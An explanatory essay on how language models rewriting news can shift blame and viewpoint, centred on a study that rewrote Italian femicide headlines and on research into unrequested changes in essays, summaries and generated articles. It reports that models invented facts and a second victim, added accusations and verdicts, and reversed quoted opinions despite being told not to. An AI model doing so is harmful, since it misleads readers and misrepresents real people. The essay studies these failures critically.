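# Values in news text rewritten by language models: who is responsible, and whether generated viewpoints should guide writing

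## The claim and the terms it uses

A language model is a computer program that produces text in response to written instructions. Journalists use such programs to shorten, polish and correct news reports. A rewritten report can keep every fact and still change readers' idea of who was at fault, which view was reasonable or how certain a claim was. This raises the questions of who should answer for the judgements that the new wording conveys, and whether a machine-generated version should guide how anyone writes. Four computational linguists briefly answered both questions in the ethics statement of a 2023 paper on Italian news reports of femicide, the killing of women because of their gender.

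*Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News* (Minnema, Lai and colleagues, 2023) opens with three descriptions of one event: "A terrible incident involving husband and wife", "Husband kills wife" and "Her love for him became fatal". The first suggests something closer to an accident than a crime, puts both spouses on equal terms, and doesn't mention a killing. The second names the killer, the act and the victim. The third makes the woman's love the grammatical subject and refers to the husband only as "him", so a reader could conclude that she died because she loved the wrong man. Minnema and colleagues set out to have a model rewrite such sentences to change how much responsibility readers attribute to the perpetrator.

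### Framing and implicit values

Framing is presenting an event so that one reading of it stands out. Writers do it through word choice, grammar, selection and order. In a much-used definition from *Framing* (1993), the communication scholar Robert Entman writes that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Writers can use frames to define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a single text need not do all four. "Husband kills wife" places the cause in the husband, "Her love for him became fatal" places it in the victim, and the "terrible incident" conveys a judgement without giving a cause.

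Entman showed how much presentation can matter by citing an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One group read about lives saved: 200 for certain, or a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72 percent chose the certain option. Another group read about the same options as deaths: 400 for certain, or a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain option. Entman also cautioned that readers bring their own ideas to a text, so a frame that researchers can find in it may have no influence on them. This caution applies to any claim about slanted wording.

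In *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, Liu (2026) uses a more recent scheme, designed for testing language models. It distinguishes framing located in evaluative words, in the grammar of agency and in the order of information. Describing a council's plan as "bold" or "reckless" is a difference in evaluative words. "Police shot a man" and "A man died in a police shooting" differ in the grammar of agency. Two reports on a riot can contain the same sentences but differ in order, if one opens with the injured officers and the other with the dead protester.

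Liu's scheme is narrower than Entman's in that it allows no operation that adds or removes a fact, whereas Entman held that what a frame omits may be as important as what it includes. The three femicide wordings are all compatible with what happened, but they give different information. A reader of "a terrible incident" does not even learn that someone is dead. "The facts stay the same" can therefore mean that nothing in the new version is false or, more strictly, that nothing from the old version is missing.

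Implicit values are judgements that a text conveys without stating them, for example about who is to blame. A single verb can convey such a judgement. *Connotation Frames* (2015), a computational study of verbs, describes this in terms of implied sentiment and presupposed value judgements. If a reporter writes that a minister "admitted" rather than "said" that costs had risen, the sentence presupposes that the rise was something to be ashamed of. The sentence states no opinion, and a fact-checker would pass it. The writer need not intend the judgement. Entman thought that communicators frame both consciously and unconsciously, and that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still convey a dominant frame.

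Saying that machine-written text contains values does not imply that the machine holds any. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic of conversations with its model Claude, counted as a value any normative consideration that appeared to influence a response, whether stated explicitly or reflected in the framing. It judged this from the responses alone. Among 308,210 conversations on matters calling for interpretation, only 1.4 percent showed no such value in the model's answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind most of these conversations, also did the labelling, and the definition is broad ("clarity" and "thoroughness" are among the most common values), so the figure does not measure moral or political slant. It does support the modest claim that a model helping with an open-ended task will nearly always favour some considerations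 over others.

### Rewriting, reframing and unrequested shifts

Rewriting is any rewording of an existing text by a model, including jobs that sound purely mechanical, such as shortening, polishing and correcting. Reframing is rewriting meant to change the perspective but keep the facts. *Controlled Neural Sentence-Level Reframing of News Articles* (Chen, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2021) describes an early attempt to automate reframing for news. The researchers took three consecutive sentences from an article, hid the middle one, and trained models to fill the gap with a sentence in a chosen frame (economic, legal, political or criminal). In one passage about an American immigration bill, the hidden sentence was about the cost of reform. A spokesman for the bill's sponsors calls on Congress to act in the legal version, while a spokesman in the criminal version complains of the growing problem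 of "illegal aliens".

The model invented both quotations. However well these outputs fit the surrounding text, they fail as reframing under the stricter standard, which is to give a new perspective without changing the facts. Chen and colleagues openly reported another such output, which attributed a remark to Senator John McCain and described him as a Democrat from New York. They wanted reframed sentences to be labeled for anyone working with this kind of technology.

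Content preservation is the degree to which a rewritten text keeps the content of its source. High content preservation does not guarantee neutral framing, as Liu's experiment shows. Liu had one model produce 540 slanted versions of 60 English news articles and kept a record of every edit. Three other models then had to diagnose the slant in each version and write a factually faithful, minimally framed article from it, without seeing the original. They scored about 0.84 out of 1 for keeping the facts, but undid only between 4.4 and 6.8 percent of the recorded edits. Even when a model had correctly identified both the type and direction of the slant, the share was only 7.1 percent (75 of 1,052 edits). The measure is somewhat harsh, since it credits only undoing recorded edits, not balancing the article in another way. Still, a newsroom that checked only names, dates and figures would have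 been reassured by articles that kept most of their slant.

An unrequested shift is a change of stance, emphasis, certainty or tone that nobody asked the model to make. Suppose a reporter asks for a shorter version of a court story, and "prosecutors allege that he knew" comes back as "he knew, according to prosecutors". The new version still attributes the claim to prosecutors but makes it sound firmer. Such shifts can occur even when the request is narrow. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found significant changes of meaning in essays even when they had asked models only for grammar edits. The same altered sentence could be reframing or an unrequested shift, depending on whether someone asked for the change.

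### How a language model rewrites a text

Suppose an editor pastes a 600-word court report into a chat window and types "Cut this to 200 words and fix the grammar." The software joins the request and the report into one long text, usually preceded by a system prompt, a further set of instructions that the editor does not see. It splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then calculates, for every token it has available, the probability that this token comes next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), after the words "So long and thanks for", the next word is "all" with a probability of 0.44 and "the" with a probability of 0.33. In the book's notation, each new token wᵢ comes from the distribution P(wᵢ | w<ᵢ), where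 w<ᵢ stands for everything before it: the system prompt, the editor's request, the court report and as much of the new version as already exists. The model therefore generates a whole new report with the old one as part of its input, whereas a human subeditor deletes words from the original and leaves the rest. Words from the source tend to recur because the source makes them probable, but this basic procedure does not guarantee that they are kept. Since the choice of token usually involves some chance, the same request can produce two different reports.

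The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next word in enormous quantities of text, and a mathematical procedure adjusts its internal numbers after each prediction to make the right word more likely. A model with only this training does not reliably follow instructions, according to *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It also reproduces the character of the internet text it learned from, including hate speech. Developers therefore continue the training on examples of requests paired with suitable responses. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that match human preferences and penalises those that do not, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. So when the editor asks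 for a shorter court report, the wording depends partly on old text and partly on what earlier raters liked, neither of which the editor chose.

The source also contributes its own slant. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Chinese news, found that changing how headlines were framed shifted four model families' judgements of how misleading or severe the news was.

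### The two claims in the ethics statement

Minnema and colleagues said they aimed to raise awareness of how perspective enters writing and to make alternative perspectives easier to reach. Their ethics statement makes two claims about how people should regard the results, and these claims are easier to examine separately.

The responsibility claim is that a text's authors bear exclusive responsibility for its views and implicit values. This is a strong claim because it covers judgements that the writer never meant to convey and may not have noticed, and because it assigns no responsibility to anyone else, such as the company that trained the model or the publisher that built it into the editing software. For a rewritten news report, the claim also depends on who counts as the author. One person may have written the source, another typed the instruction and a third approved the result, while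 the model supplied most of the words.

According to the claim against prescriptive use, generated versions are not "true" or "better", and nobody should use them to tell people how to write. Their proper role is as "scientific analysis tools". The claim combines a judgement about the texts with a rule about how to use them, and someone could accept one without the other. A newspaper might think a generated headline better than its reporter's but decline to impose it, out of respect for the reporter's independence. It might also impose generated wording to keep a uniform style, without believing that the wording was truer.

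Prescriptive use means treating a generated version as the better or correct way to write the text. For example, an editing system that checks crime headlines might mark a reporter's headline, "Her love for him became fatal", as an error, show "Husband kills wife" as the correction, and hold the story until the reporter accepts it.

Analytic use means comparing a generated version with the original to see what the original wording does. At another paper, the same headline has already run. The crime desk has a model produce several alternatives, including "Husband kills wife", and the reporters discuss them at a weekly meeting. They notice that the printed headline mentions the woman's feelings and leaves out the killing. They may well write differently afterwards, perhaps in words that appear in none of the alternatives. The same generated sentence may change what either paper prints, but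 the first newsroom treats it as reason enough for the change, while the reporters in the second need a reason of their own.

The responsibility claim, which concerns who has to answer for a text, is logically independent of the claim against prescriptive use, which concerns what should settle the text's wording. A reporter who adds "alleged" on a lawyer's advice still answers for the story, and was still right to take the advice. Similarly, a writer may be fully responsible for a headline and right to follow a model's suggestion about it. It is also possible that a publisher shares responsibility for the headline, so the writer's responsibility is not "exclusive", and that generated wording is still a bad standard to hold reporters to.

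The same evidence can therefore be strong support for one claim and irrelevant to the other. If readers of rewritten femicide reports judged blame more fairly, that would bear on whether newsrooms should adopt such wording, but it would not settle who is responsible for it. If a publisher's software changed a headline after the reporter had filed it, there would be reason to doubt that the reporter alone was responsible, even if the new headline were better.

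## How wording assigns blame, and how a model was made to change it

### The grammar of blame

In the active sentence "He killed her", the killer is the subject of the verb and the victim is its object. A reporter writing in English cannot delete "he" and keep the rest. The passive version, "She was killed by him", makes the victim the subject and moves the killer into a phrase at the end, which the reporter can drop and still have a complete sentence, "She was killed". Linguists call whoever performs an action the agent, so this shorter version is an agentless passive.

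Some verbs, such as "die", have no grammatical role for the person who caused the event. "She died" is equally true of a woman who was murdered and one who died of old age. Nouns let a writer leave out even more. "A fatal stabbing" implies that someone used a knife but mentions neither attacker nor victim, and "the tragedy" could also describe an earthquake. In a 2021 study of Italian local newspapers, the linguists Erica Pinelli and Chiara Zanchi found that such constructions correspond to different degrees of responsibility attributed to the man who killed. Minnema, Gemelli and colleagues (2022), in *Dead or Murdered?*, summarise the resulting scale, which runs from active sentences, through passives and verbs that present an event as happening by itself, to nouns, which push both killer and victim into the background.

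Blame depends on the subject of a sentence as well as the voice of its verb. "Her husband's jealousy killed her" is active and has a direct object, but its subject is an emotion. "Blinded by jealousy, he killed her" makes the killer the subject, but the opening phrase suggests he was not fully in control. An active verb can also shift blame onto the injured person. If a driver opens a car door into the path of a bicycle, the headline could read "Car driver opens door and hits cyclist" or "Cyclist slams into car door". *Responsibility Framing under the Magnifying Lens of NLP* (Minnema, Ruggiero and colleagues, 2022) applies the same kind of analysis to Italian press coverage of femicides and Dutch and Flemish news coverage of traffic crashes.

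*Reimagining Data Work* (2026) lists active wording, such as "he killed his wife", among good practices for femicide news. An active sentence needs an agent, so a writer rewording "a fatal stabbing" has to know who did the stabbing or else write "someone". Italian is slightly more flexible because a headline can begin with the verb, as in "uccide l'ex compagna" ("kills ex-partner"), but readers can still tell from the verb form that a person did it. The passive can also be an honest choice, for example when police don't know who the killer is or when a reporter wants the story to begin with the woman who died.

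### What readers make of the wording

Psychologists have studied the passive voice in accounts of violence for decades. Henley, Miller and Beazley wrote about it in a 1995 paper on syntax and sexual violence. In a 2002 paper, Bohner treated the passive as an expression of how responsible the writer thinks the victim is. According to Minnema and colleagues, this research shows that putting the agent of violence in the background obscures his responsibility and promotes victim blaming. The connection may run in both directions, since a writer who already partly blames the victim may prefer the passive.

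Chiara Meluzzi and colleagues tested the idea in Italian in 2021. They created artificial reports of gender-based violence and surveyed readers, whose judgements of the perpetrator's and victim's responsibility fitted the scale that Pinelli and Zanchi had described. In 2022, Minnema and colleagues ran a much larger survey using real sentences from the RAI Femicides Corpus, a collection of 2,734 Italian news articles. They sampled equal numbers of sentences for each type of wording. In total, 240 people, mostly students with an average age of 23, rated 400 sentences. Each participant rated 50 sentences on only one of three questions, because the reading was tiring and distressing. The questions were where the sentence directs attention, what it presents as the cause of the death, and whom it accuses. Participants gave separate scores to the murderer and to other candidates, such as an object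 or an emotion.

The average scores for attention, on a scale from 0 to 5, differed widely between types of wording:

| Type of wording | Focus on the killer | Focus on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Killing, active ("he murdered her") | 3.90 | 2.66 |
| Killing, passive ("she was killed") | 1.95 | 3.43 |
| Killing, noun ("the murder") | 2.01 | 2.39 |
| Death, verb ("she died") | 1.87 | 3.92 |
| Death, noun ("her death") | 0.97 | 3.25 |
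| Catastrophe, noun ("the tragedy") | 1.32 | 2.71 |

Passive sentences drew half as much attention to the killer as active ones. The noun "murder" drew at least as much attention to him as the passive did, so the scale is less regular than the theory suggests. The comparison is imperfect because the averages for the passive combine sentences that name the killer with those that leave him out, and because real sentences differ in more than their grammar.

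Attention also differs from blame. Across all sentences, the average blame scores were 2.35 for the murderer, 1.36 for no one, 0.82 for an emotion or other abstract concept, and 0.49 for the victim. Participants rarely thought a sentence blamed the woman, and more often thought it blamed no one. They rated what a sentence conveys, not whom they held responsible themselves. A student can notice that a headline plays down the killer's responsibility and still blame him completely, which is consistent with Entman's caution about readers.

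Experiments that randomly assign people to different versions of a report come closer to measuring influence. In the five experiments of *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts*, participants read one of several fictionalised news reports about an alleged sexual assault, a physical assault or an incident of police violence. Wording can favour either side of an unproven allegation, and the headline and text of the alleged assault reports presented either the accuser or the accused as the victim, or neither. As the title indicates, this choice affected attitudes.

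Tone is harder to isolate than grammar, because reporters who differ in tone usually choose different facts too. Gardiner, Tohidi and Haider (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Media Bias on News Readers*, describe a pilot experiment that used a language model to separate tone from the choice of facts. Tohidi and Haider collected articles about the American central bank's interest-rate rise of March 2023. They had GPT-4 label every sentence as fact, opinion or quotation, and as positive, negative or neutral, then removed duplicate facts. A GPT model then wrote new articles from this material. It received 16 positive facts for a positive selection and 16 negative facts for a negative one. For a positive tone, it received four positive quotations and opinions and an instruction to write positively. Three kinds of selection and three kinds of tone give nine combinations, but the researchers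 dropped the two that paired positive facts with a negative tone or negative facts with a positive tone, because they considered them unrealistic.

Reading one slightly slanted article significantly changed people's perceptions of the topic, whether the slant came from the facts or from the presentation. Negative articles had a stronger effect than positive ones. The versions that differed in tone but shared the same facts are the most relevant here, but they don't completely isolate the effect of wording, because the quotations and opinions changed too. Tohidi and Haider pursued the subject with Duncan Watts in *Rethinking News Framing with Large Language Models* (2025) and found that a change of tone can affect how readers interpret a story even when the facts stay the same.

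Most of these articles would pass a fact-check. *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment, also using articles from a language model, in which false information was no more persuasive than factual but selectively framed information.

### Earlier systems for changing a slant

Computer scientists were already building programs to change the slant of news when the femicide study appeared. Early work focused on headlines, and a system that Chen and colleagues built in 2018 to flip their political bias tended to discard much of their content too. Liu, Jia and Vosoughi (2021), in *A Transformer-based Framework for Neutralizing and Reversing the Political Polarity*, tried to avoid this with a system that finds the sentences that make an article liberal or conservative and rewrites only those. They wanted people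 on opposite political sides to be able to read the same content in terms they could accept. Human evaluators judged that the system changed the slant without making articles less readable, but Liu and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee the underlying message would survive, because it might depend on the writer's careful choice of words.

Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the 2021 system that replaced a sentence with one in a chosen frame. In a small trial, two judges scored the sentences from 0 to 2 for how well they fitted the surrounding text and how clearly they expressed the frame. The version with the strongest framing scored 0.89 for the frame and 0.50 for fit, while the version with the best fit scored 0.57 for the frame and 1.35 for fit. To give a passage about gay marriage an economic frame, the strongest-framing version produced a quotation from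 a new and irrelevant speaker, "a spokesman for the tobacco industry".

### The task and the data in the femicide study

*Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News* gave a model the more specific task of rewriting a sentence about an act of violence so that it describes the same facts but makes the perpetrator seem more responsible. One example turns "Woman murdered by husband" into "Man murders wife", which changes only the grammar. Another turns "A fatal stabbing" into "Someone stabbed another person to death". The noun becomes an active verb, which needs a subject and an object. In the rewrite, these are unidentified people, although "another person" still rules out a self-inflicted wound.

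The researchers started from the same 2,734 articles as the 2022 survey, though they count 582 femicides and 198 other cases of violence in the collection, while the earlier paper counts 937 femicides. They had the 240 participants' ratings for 400 sentences, and estimates for another 7,754 from a program that the earlier team had trained on those ratings. Using both sets, they could pair a sentence that put less blame than average on the killer with one about the same case that put more than average on him.

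Two sentences about the same case may describe different events, such as the killing and the trial, so the researchers checked a subset of 1,120 sentences by hand and kept pairs that overlapped substantially in the specific events they described. This gave 2,571 pairs, or 304 if each sentence could appear only once. Even these pairs were far from being paraphrases. The low-blame and high-blame sentences scored 0.015 against each other on BLEU, a standard measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. A model that learned to imitate the high-blame sentences would therefore also learn to change the content.

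### How the models learned to move blame

One of the two models was mBART, a multilingual text model that the researchers could train themselves. They had no real before-and-after examples, so they used back-translation, a technique from machine translation. They trained two copies of the model, one to raise the blame in a sentence and one to lower it. The lowering copy took a real high-blame sentence and produced a low-blame version. The raising copy was then trained to reconstruct the original from that version. The process also ran in the opposite direction, so each copy kept producing training data for the other.

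In some runs, the input also included details of the case, such as the names of the victim and perpetrator, their relationship, the weapon and the place. The researchers tried putting these details before the sentence and after it. The details could supply the grammatical agent missing from a sentence such as "woman found dead" by identifying who had killed her.

The other model was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered as a paid service. The researchers could give it instructions but could not retrain it. Their simplest prompt, in Italian, was "Rewrite the sentence and concentrate on the culprit". In a longer prompt, they asked for sentences that put all the blame on "the killer" and gave ten randomly chosen pairs as examples.

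They found a better method partly by accident. When they gave GPT-3 some low-blame and high-blame pairs and asked it to explain the difference, it produced a usable definition: low-blame sentences tend to be shorter and do not explicitly blame the murderer, while high-blame sentences are more direct and do blame him. Two of the researchers each turned this definition into a prompt, used it to rewrite five sentences, and picked the pairs with the greatest contrast in blame and the most similar content. These pairs served as examples in the final prompts, called *iter-1* and *iter-2*.

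The words "culprit", "killer" and "murderer" in these instructions presuppose that somebody is guilty. That is reasonable for a study of past cases, in which the outcome is usually known, but much less suitable for a report written the morning after a death, in which the writer may say only that the police suspect someone.

### Scores for blame and for similarity

A successful rewrite had to put more blame on the perpetrator and still resemble the original. The researchers measured blame with the same program that had labelled most of their sentences. On its scale, zero is the average sentence and one point is one standard deviation. The original sentences averaged −0.51, and the high-blame sentences paired with them averaged 0.45. All the models raised the average score. mBART reached 0.28 when given the case details first, GPT-3 with *iter-1* reached 0.11, and the other versions stayed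 below zero. The program accounts for about 61 percent of the variation in readers' blame ratings, so it is a fair but imprecise substitute for readers. Using it both to sort the data and to grade the results also risks some circularity.

Human raters provided a separate check. They saw up to seven rewrites of each of 50 sentences and scored each rewrite for how responsible the perpetrator seemed and how much of the original content it kept, both out of 10. The ratings in *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News* also include a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low when either of its parts is low:

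| Version | Blame on perpetrator | Similarity to original | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBART, sentence only | 2.14 | 7.72 | 3.34 |
| mBART, sentence then details | 2.50 | 6.78 | 3.65 |
| mBART, details then sentence (*meta-src*) | 4.50 | 3.62 | 4.01 |
| GPT-3, plain prompt | 2.77 | 6.52 | 3.89 |
| GPT-3, ten random pairs | 2.08 | 8.17 | 3.31 |
| GPT-3, *iter-1* | 3.57 | 7.97 | 4.98 |
| GPT-3, *iter-2* | 3.84 | 6.60 | 4.85 |

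The version that assigned the most blame, *meta-src*, kept the least of the original. Prompting GPT-3 with ten random pairs produced the sentences that were most similar to the original and assigned the least blame. The researchers judged *iter-1* the best compromise. The harmonic mean of its two averages is actually 4.93, which would not change the ranking. The blame score for *iter-1* was only 3.57 out of 10, and even the hand-picked examples in its prompt scored no more than 5.20.

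These figures are weak evidence. Only four people rated the main outputs in what the researchers call a pilot, and all were women from the researchers' personal network. The average age across this panel and a smaller one for the prompt examples was 46, so the raters were a generation older than the students in the 2022 survey. Women in that survey gave the murderer lower blame scores than men did (2.07 against 2.75), so a mixed panel might have given different scores. Agreement between pairs of raters was moderate, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 for blame.

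The original sentences also have no human score, so it is hard to tell how far readers thought the blame had moved. The versions that stayed closest to their sources scored a little over 2, which suggests that *iter-1* gained perhaps a point and a half. Because raters compared each rewrite with its source, not with what had happened, a high similarity score did not show that the new sentence was true.

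### Two rewritten sentences

In the original headline of one of the study's two printed examples, a woman was found dead at home and her partner is suspected. GPT-3 with the *iter-1* prompt returned almost the same headline, but with the partner as "the principal suspect".

The change increases the blame and adds a claim about the investigation. "Suspected" leaves open whether the police suspect others and how strongly they suspect anyone, while "principal suspect" means that he ranks first among the suspects. GPT-3 had no information about the case beyond the headline, which did not support that claim.

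mBART, which had the case details, went further. Its version names the man and the woman and states that he "has been arrested" for the murder, before ending, a little clumsily, with the original remark that her partner is suspected. The real high-blame headline about the case also reports an arrest, so this seems to have been correct. But an arrest was not among the kinds of detail that the researchers had selected for the model. mBART may simply have learned that high-blame sentences often mention one. Had the police not yet arrested anybody, the same habit would have produced a false report about a named person.

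In the other example, the original quotes someone asking, "How do you want us to feel, when there have been two deaths?" According to the paired headline, a man had stabbed his former partner to death and then killed himself. The quotation mentions neither a killer nor a victim, so there is no blame in it to increase. GPT-3 kept the question and explained the two deaths by adding that a man had killed his ex-wife and then his new partner.

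The model had turned a killing followed by a suicide into the murder of two women. This may have happened because the prompt required a killer and the source contained two deaths, which a man who killed two people would account for. The result reads well and keeps nearly all of the original, which raises its similarity score. But it misstates how one of the two people died and invents a second murdered woman. Because the invention appears inside a quotation, a real speaker seems to accuse someone of a crime that did not happen.

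mBART avoided this error by abandoning the quotation. It used the case details to write a new sentence, in which a named man killed his wife with a knife. The researchers call this factually correct, although the paired headline calls the woman his ex-partner. The speaker's question and the man's own death have both disappeared. A low score for similarity would flag such an omission, though not an invention like GPT-3's.

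The researchers recognised the difficulty of rewriting a source sentence that lacks details about the event, and noted that GPT-3 often adds invented ones. They generally aimed to move blame towards the perpetrator, but many sentences in crime reporting do not mention one. To foreground a perpetrator in such a sentence, a model has to add information that the sentence does not contain. A human editor could look up the case, or return the sentence unchanged with a note that it does not identify who was responsible.

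The problem is most serious for a suspect who has not yet stood trial. Once a case is finished, "Man murders wife" can state more clearly what a court has established, but on the day of an arrest the same headline presents as fact something the court still has to decide. Words such as "suspected", "charged" and "alleged" reduce the apparent blame to reflect that guilt is not yet certain. A system that treats more blame as a better result would count removing or strengthening these words as an improvement.

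A sentence can be more direct without doing this. "Police suspect man of killing his partner" uses active verbs, identifies the person under suspicion and attributes the accusation to the police. To write such sentences reliably, a model would need a rule that legal status is part of the content and must not change. The task definition required the "same facts", but neither the blame score nor the similarity score specifically measured whether legal status stayed the same.

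The models sometimes added opinions as well. *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News* reports in its ethics statement that some models occasionally declared that the killer had no right to live, though nobody had asked for such a verdict. The verdict changes no fact about the killing and increases the blame, so it could literally satisfy the task. Few editors would accept it in a news report, which suggests that keeping the facts the same and increasing responsibility is too loose a description of a good rewrite.

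### What has changed since

Both models were superseded long ago, so their clumsiness tells us little about present systems. The study used *text-davinci-002*, the newest version of GPT-3 available at the time, which gave different answers each time it received the same prompt. By 2024 Tohidi and Haider were using GPT models to produce whole articles with a chosen tone, which the models in the femicide study could hardly have done. The missing agent is a different problem, because a more capable model given only "two deaths" still lacks information about who died or how. It may be better at detecting this gap, depending on the model and its instructions.

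No one seems to have repeated the femicide experiment with a current model. In the closest newer test, by Liu in 2026, three models had to undo a known slant in English news. One type of slanting edit changed the grammatical subject, the voice of the verb or the prominence of a source, but left it clear who had done what. The Italian researchers worked with largely the same devices. The models reversed between 6.1 and 9.1 percent of these edits. Two of them did slightly better on these edits than on evaluative words, and the third did the same on both.

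The models were worse at recognising grammatical slant than at recognising loaded words. On a scale from 0 to 1, DeepSeek's model scored zero for identifying grammatical slant, Alibaba's Qwen 0.16 and Moonshot's Kimi 0.42, compared with 0.39 to 0.60 for loaded words. But Kimi also reported a problem in about three quarters of the articles that nobody had slanted. Letting the models reason at length before answering did not help consistently. On the most heavily slanted articles, it raised the share of reversed edits by about two percentage points for DeepSeek, lowered it by about two for Qwen and left it unchanged for Kimi.

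The two results are not directly comparable because the task in Liu was to reduce framing, while the task in the Italian study was to increase blame. But the newer experiment shows that current models still handle the grammar that assigns responsibility poorly.

Newer models still alter quotations. In *Fair or Framed?* (2025), Yoo and Shin had seven models write news articles from supplied political opinions and explicitly told them not to distort those opinions. In 33 to 38 percent of the quotations, the models changed a supporter's statement so that it expressed the opposite view.

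## What models change in a text without being asked

The seven models in *Fair or Framed?* reversed what supporters had said without being asked to. Models also make unrequested changes like this in much smaller tasks than writing an article. Researchers have looked for them in corrected essays, news summaries, translations and edited reports. The most detailed evidence on correction comes from student essays, so it applies to newsrooms only indirectly.

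### A grammar correction that reversed an argument

In 2021, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, in the style of an opinion piece for a local newspaper. An expert commented on each draft and the students revised it. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so their revisions show how people edit without it. Abdulhai and colleagues later gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They used five kinds of instruction: revise the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, finish the essay from its first paragraph, or expand it.

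One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Told to revise for grammar, Claude Haiku changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but still concluded that America is not ready. The change reversed the student's comparison. The benefits are now at least as great as the drawbacks, which is a reason against the conclusion.

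The model also deleted "perhaps", which made the conclusion firmer. It then softened the conclusion by adding that the country would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently and "truly reap their advantages". The model also added that the tension of the changeover would last until production costs fell. None of these changes corrects a grammatical error, and a hurried reader could easily miss the reversal because the new sentence has the same structure and subject matter as the old one.

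Abdulhai and colleagues compared whole essays using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together. The students' own revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions, while the models moved them further, in a common direction, into a region where no student's essay lay. In general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent and increased adjectives by 57 to 90 percent, while the students changed each by less than about 5 percent. The models also used more positive and more negative words, and tended to replace personal experience with impersonal argument.

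The evidence about narrow requests is weaker than it first appears. The prompt for "minimal" edits was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which encourages changes to every sentence. The grammar prompt was narrower, but in the main experiment the models also received the expert's comments, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning. A model given "revise this essay for grammar" along with advice on the argument has conflicting evidence of what the writer wants. The remark about production costs may have come from such advice.

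When the researchers left out the comments, grammar corrections stayed close to the original essays. On one embedding scale, the three models shifted the essays by 0.010 to 0.013. With the comments, the shift was 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. On a second scale, GPT-5 mini shifted essays by 0.051 when correcting grammar without comments and by 0.240 when given the "minimal" prompt to rewrite them. So current models can correct grammar fairly faithfully, at least on average, but whether they do depends strongly on the instruction. A reporter who pastes an editor's notes into the chat along with "fix the grammar" is in effect asking for more than grammar corrections.

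An average over whole essays can still obscure a serious change. Swapping "perks" and "cons" in one sentence would barely change the embedding of a long essay, but it might reverse the argument. The small shifts suggest that models usually preserve the topic and most of the content, but someone still has to check that the conclusion has not changed.

### Towards the middle, or to one side

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write unaided and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. In the second group, 27 people used it to generate much of their essay, and the other 28 used it to generate less than 40 percent of their text or none.

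The share of essays that took neither side, as judged by GPT-4o, was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than among people who wrote unaided. This is a relative increase, such as a rise from 30 to about 51 percent. The study randomly assigned access to the model, but people with access chose how much to use it, and those with no firm view about money may have been readier to let it write for them. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would have avoided this problem. The light users' essays resembled those of people without access, perhaps because light use changes little or because people with clear opinions prefer to write for themselves.

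Some news research has also found that models shift text towards the political centre. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, had nine models summarise 1,000 American news articles labelled left, centre or right. One of the prompts asked for a faithful summary. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled each summary from its text alone. Grok 4 preserved the political leaning best, but even when it was asked for a faithful summary, its summaries matched the source's label only 44 percent of the time. Most of the mismatched summaries were labelled "centre".

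Part of this drift may come from the labelling. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the nine models at identifying an article's leaning, matched the existing labels for only 48 percent of full articles. All the commercial models, including Gemini, labelled too many articles "centre". A summary could therefore keep its source's leaning and still get a "centre" label. Kennedy and colleagues also note that many of the original articles had no pronounced slant.

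In *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2025) studied language models' summaries of 20,344 news articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Summaries from several well-known models leaned towards the Democrats, most strongly on guns and healthcare.

For *Fair or Framed?*, Yoo and Shin gave each model ten invented interview statements on a political topic and varied the balance from one left-wing statement and nine right-wing ones to the reverse. The models wrote 10,850 articles on 31 topics. When the statements were evenly balanced, an average of only 11 percent of the articles were neutral, and the models ranged from 6.5 to 23.9 percent.

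The altered quotations are a clearer case of an unrequested shift than the low share of neutral articles, because the prompt prohibited distortion but described the model as a journalist with no obligation to be neutral. For the DeepSeek model, 67 percent of the altered quotations turned a right-wing speaker into a left-wing one. For GPT-4o, the figure was 52 percent, so its alterations went almost equally in both directions.

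A model's answers to political questions may also be a poor guide to how it edits. When Yoo and Shin asked GPT-4o to choose between paired left-wing and right-wing statements, it chose the left-wing one 98 percent of the time, yet 47 percent of the news articles it wrote leaned right. The supplied statements evidently influenced it a good deal. Across these experiments, the direction of change depends on the task, the source and the model, so the results do not support a general rule that models make texts either more neutral or more left-wing.

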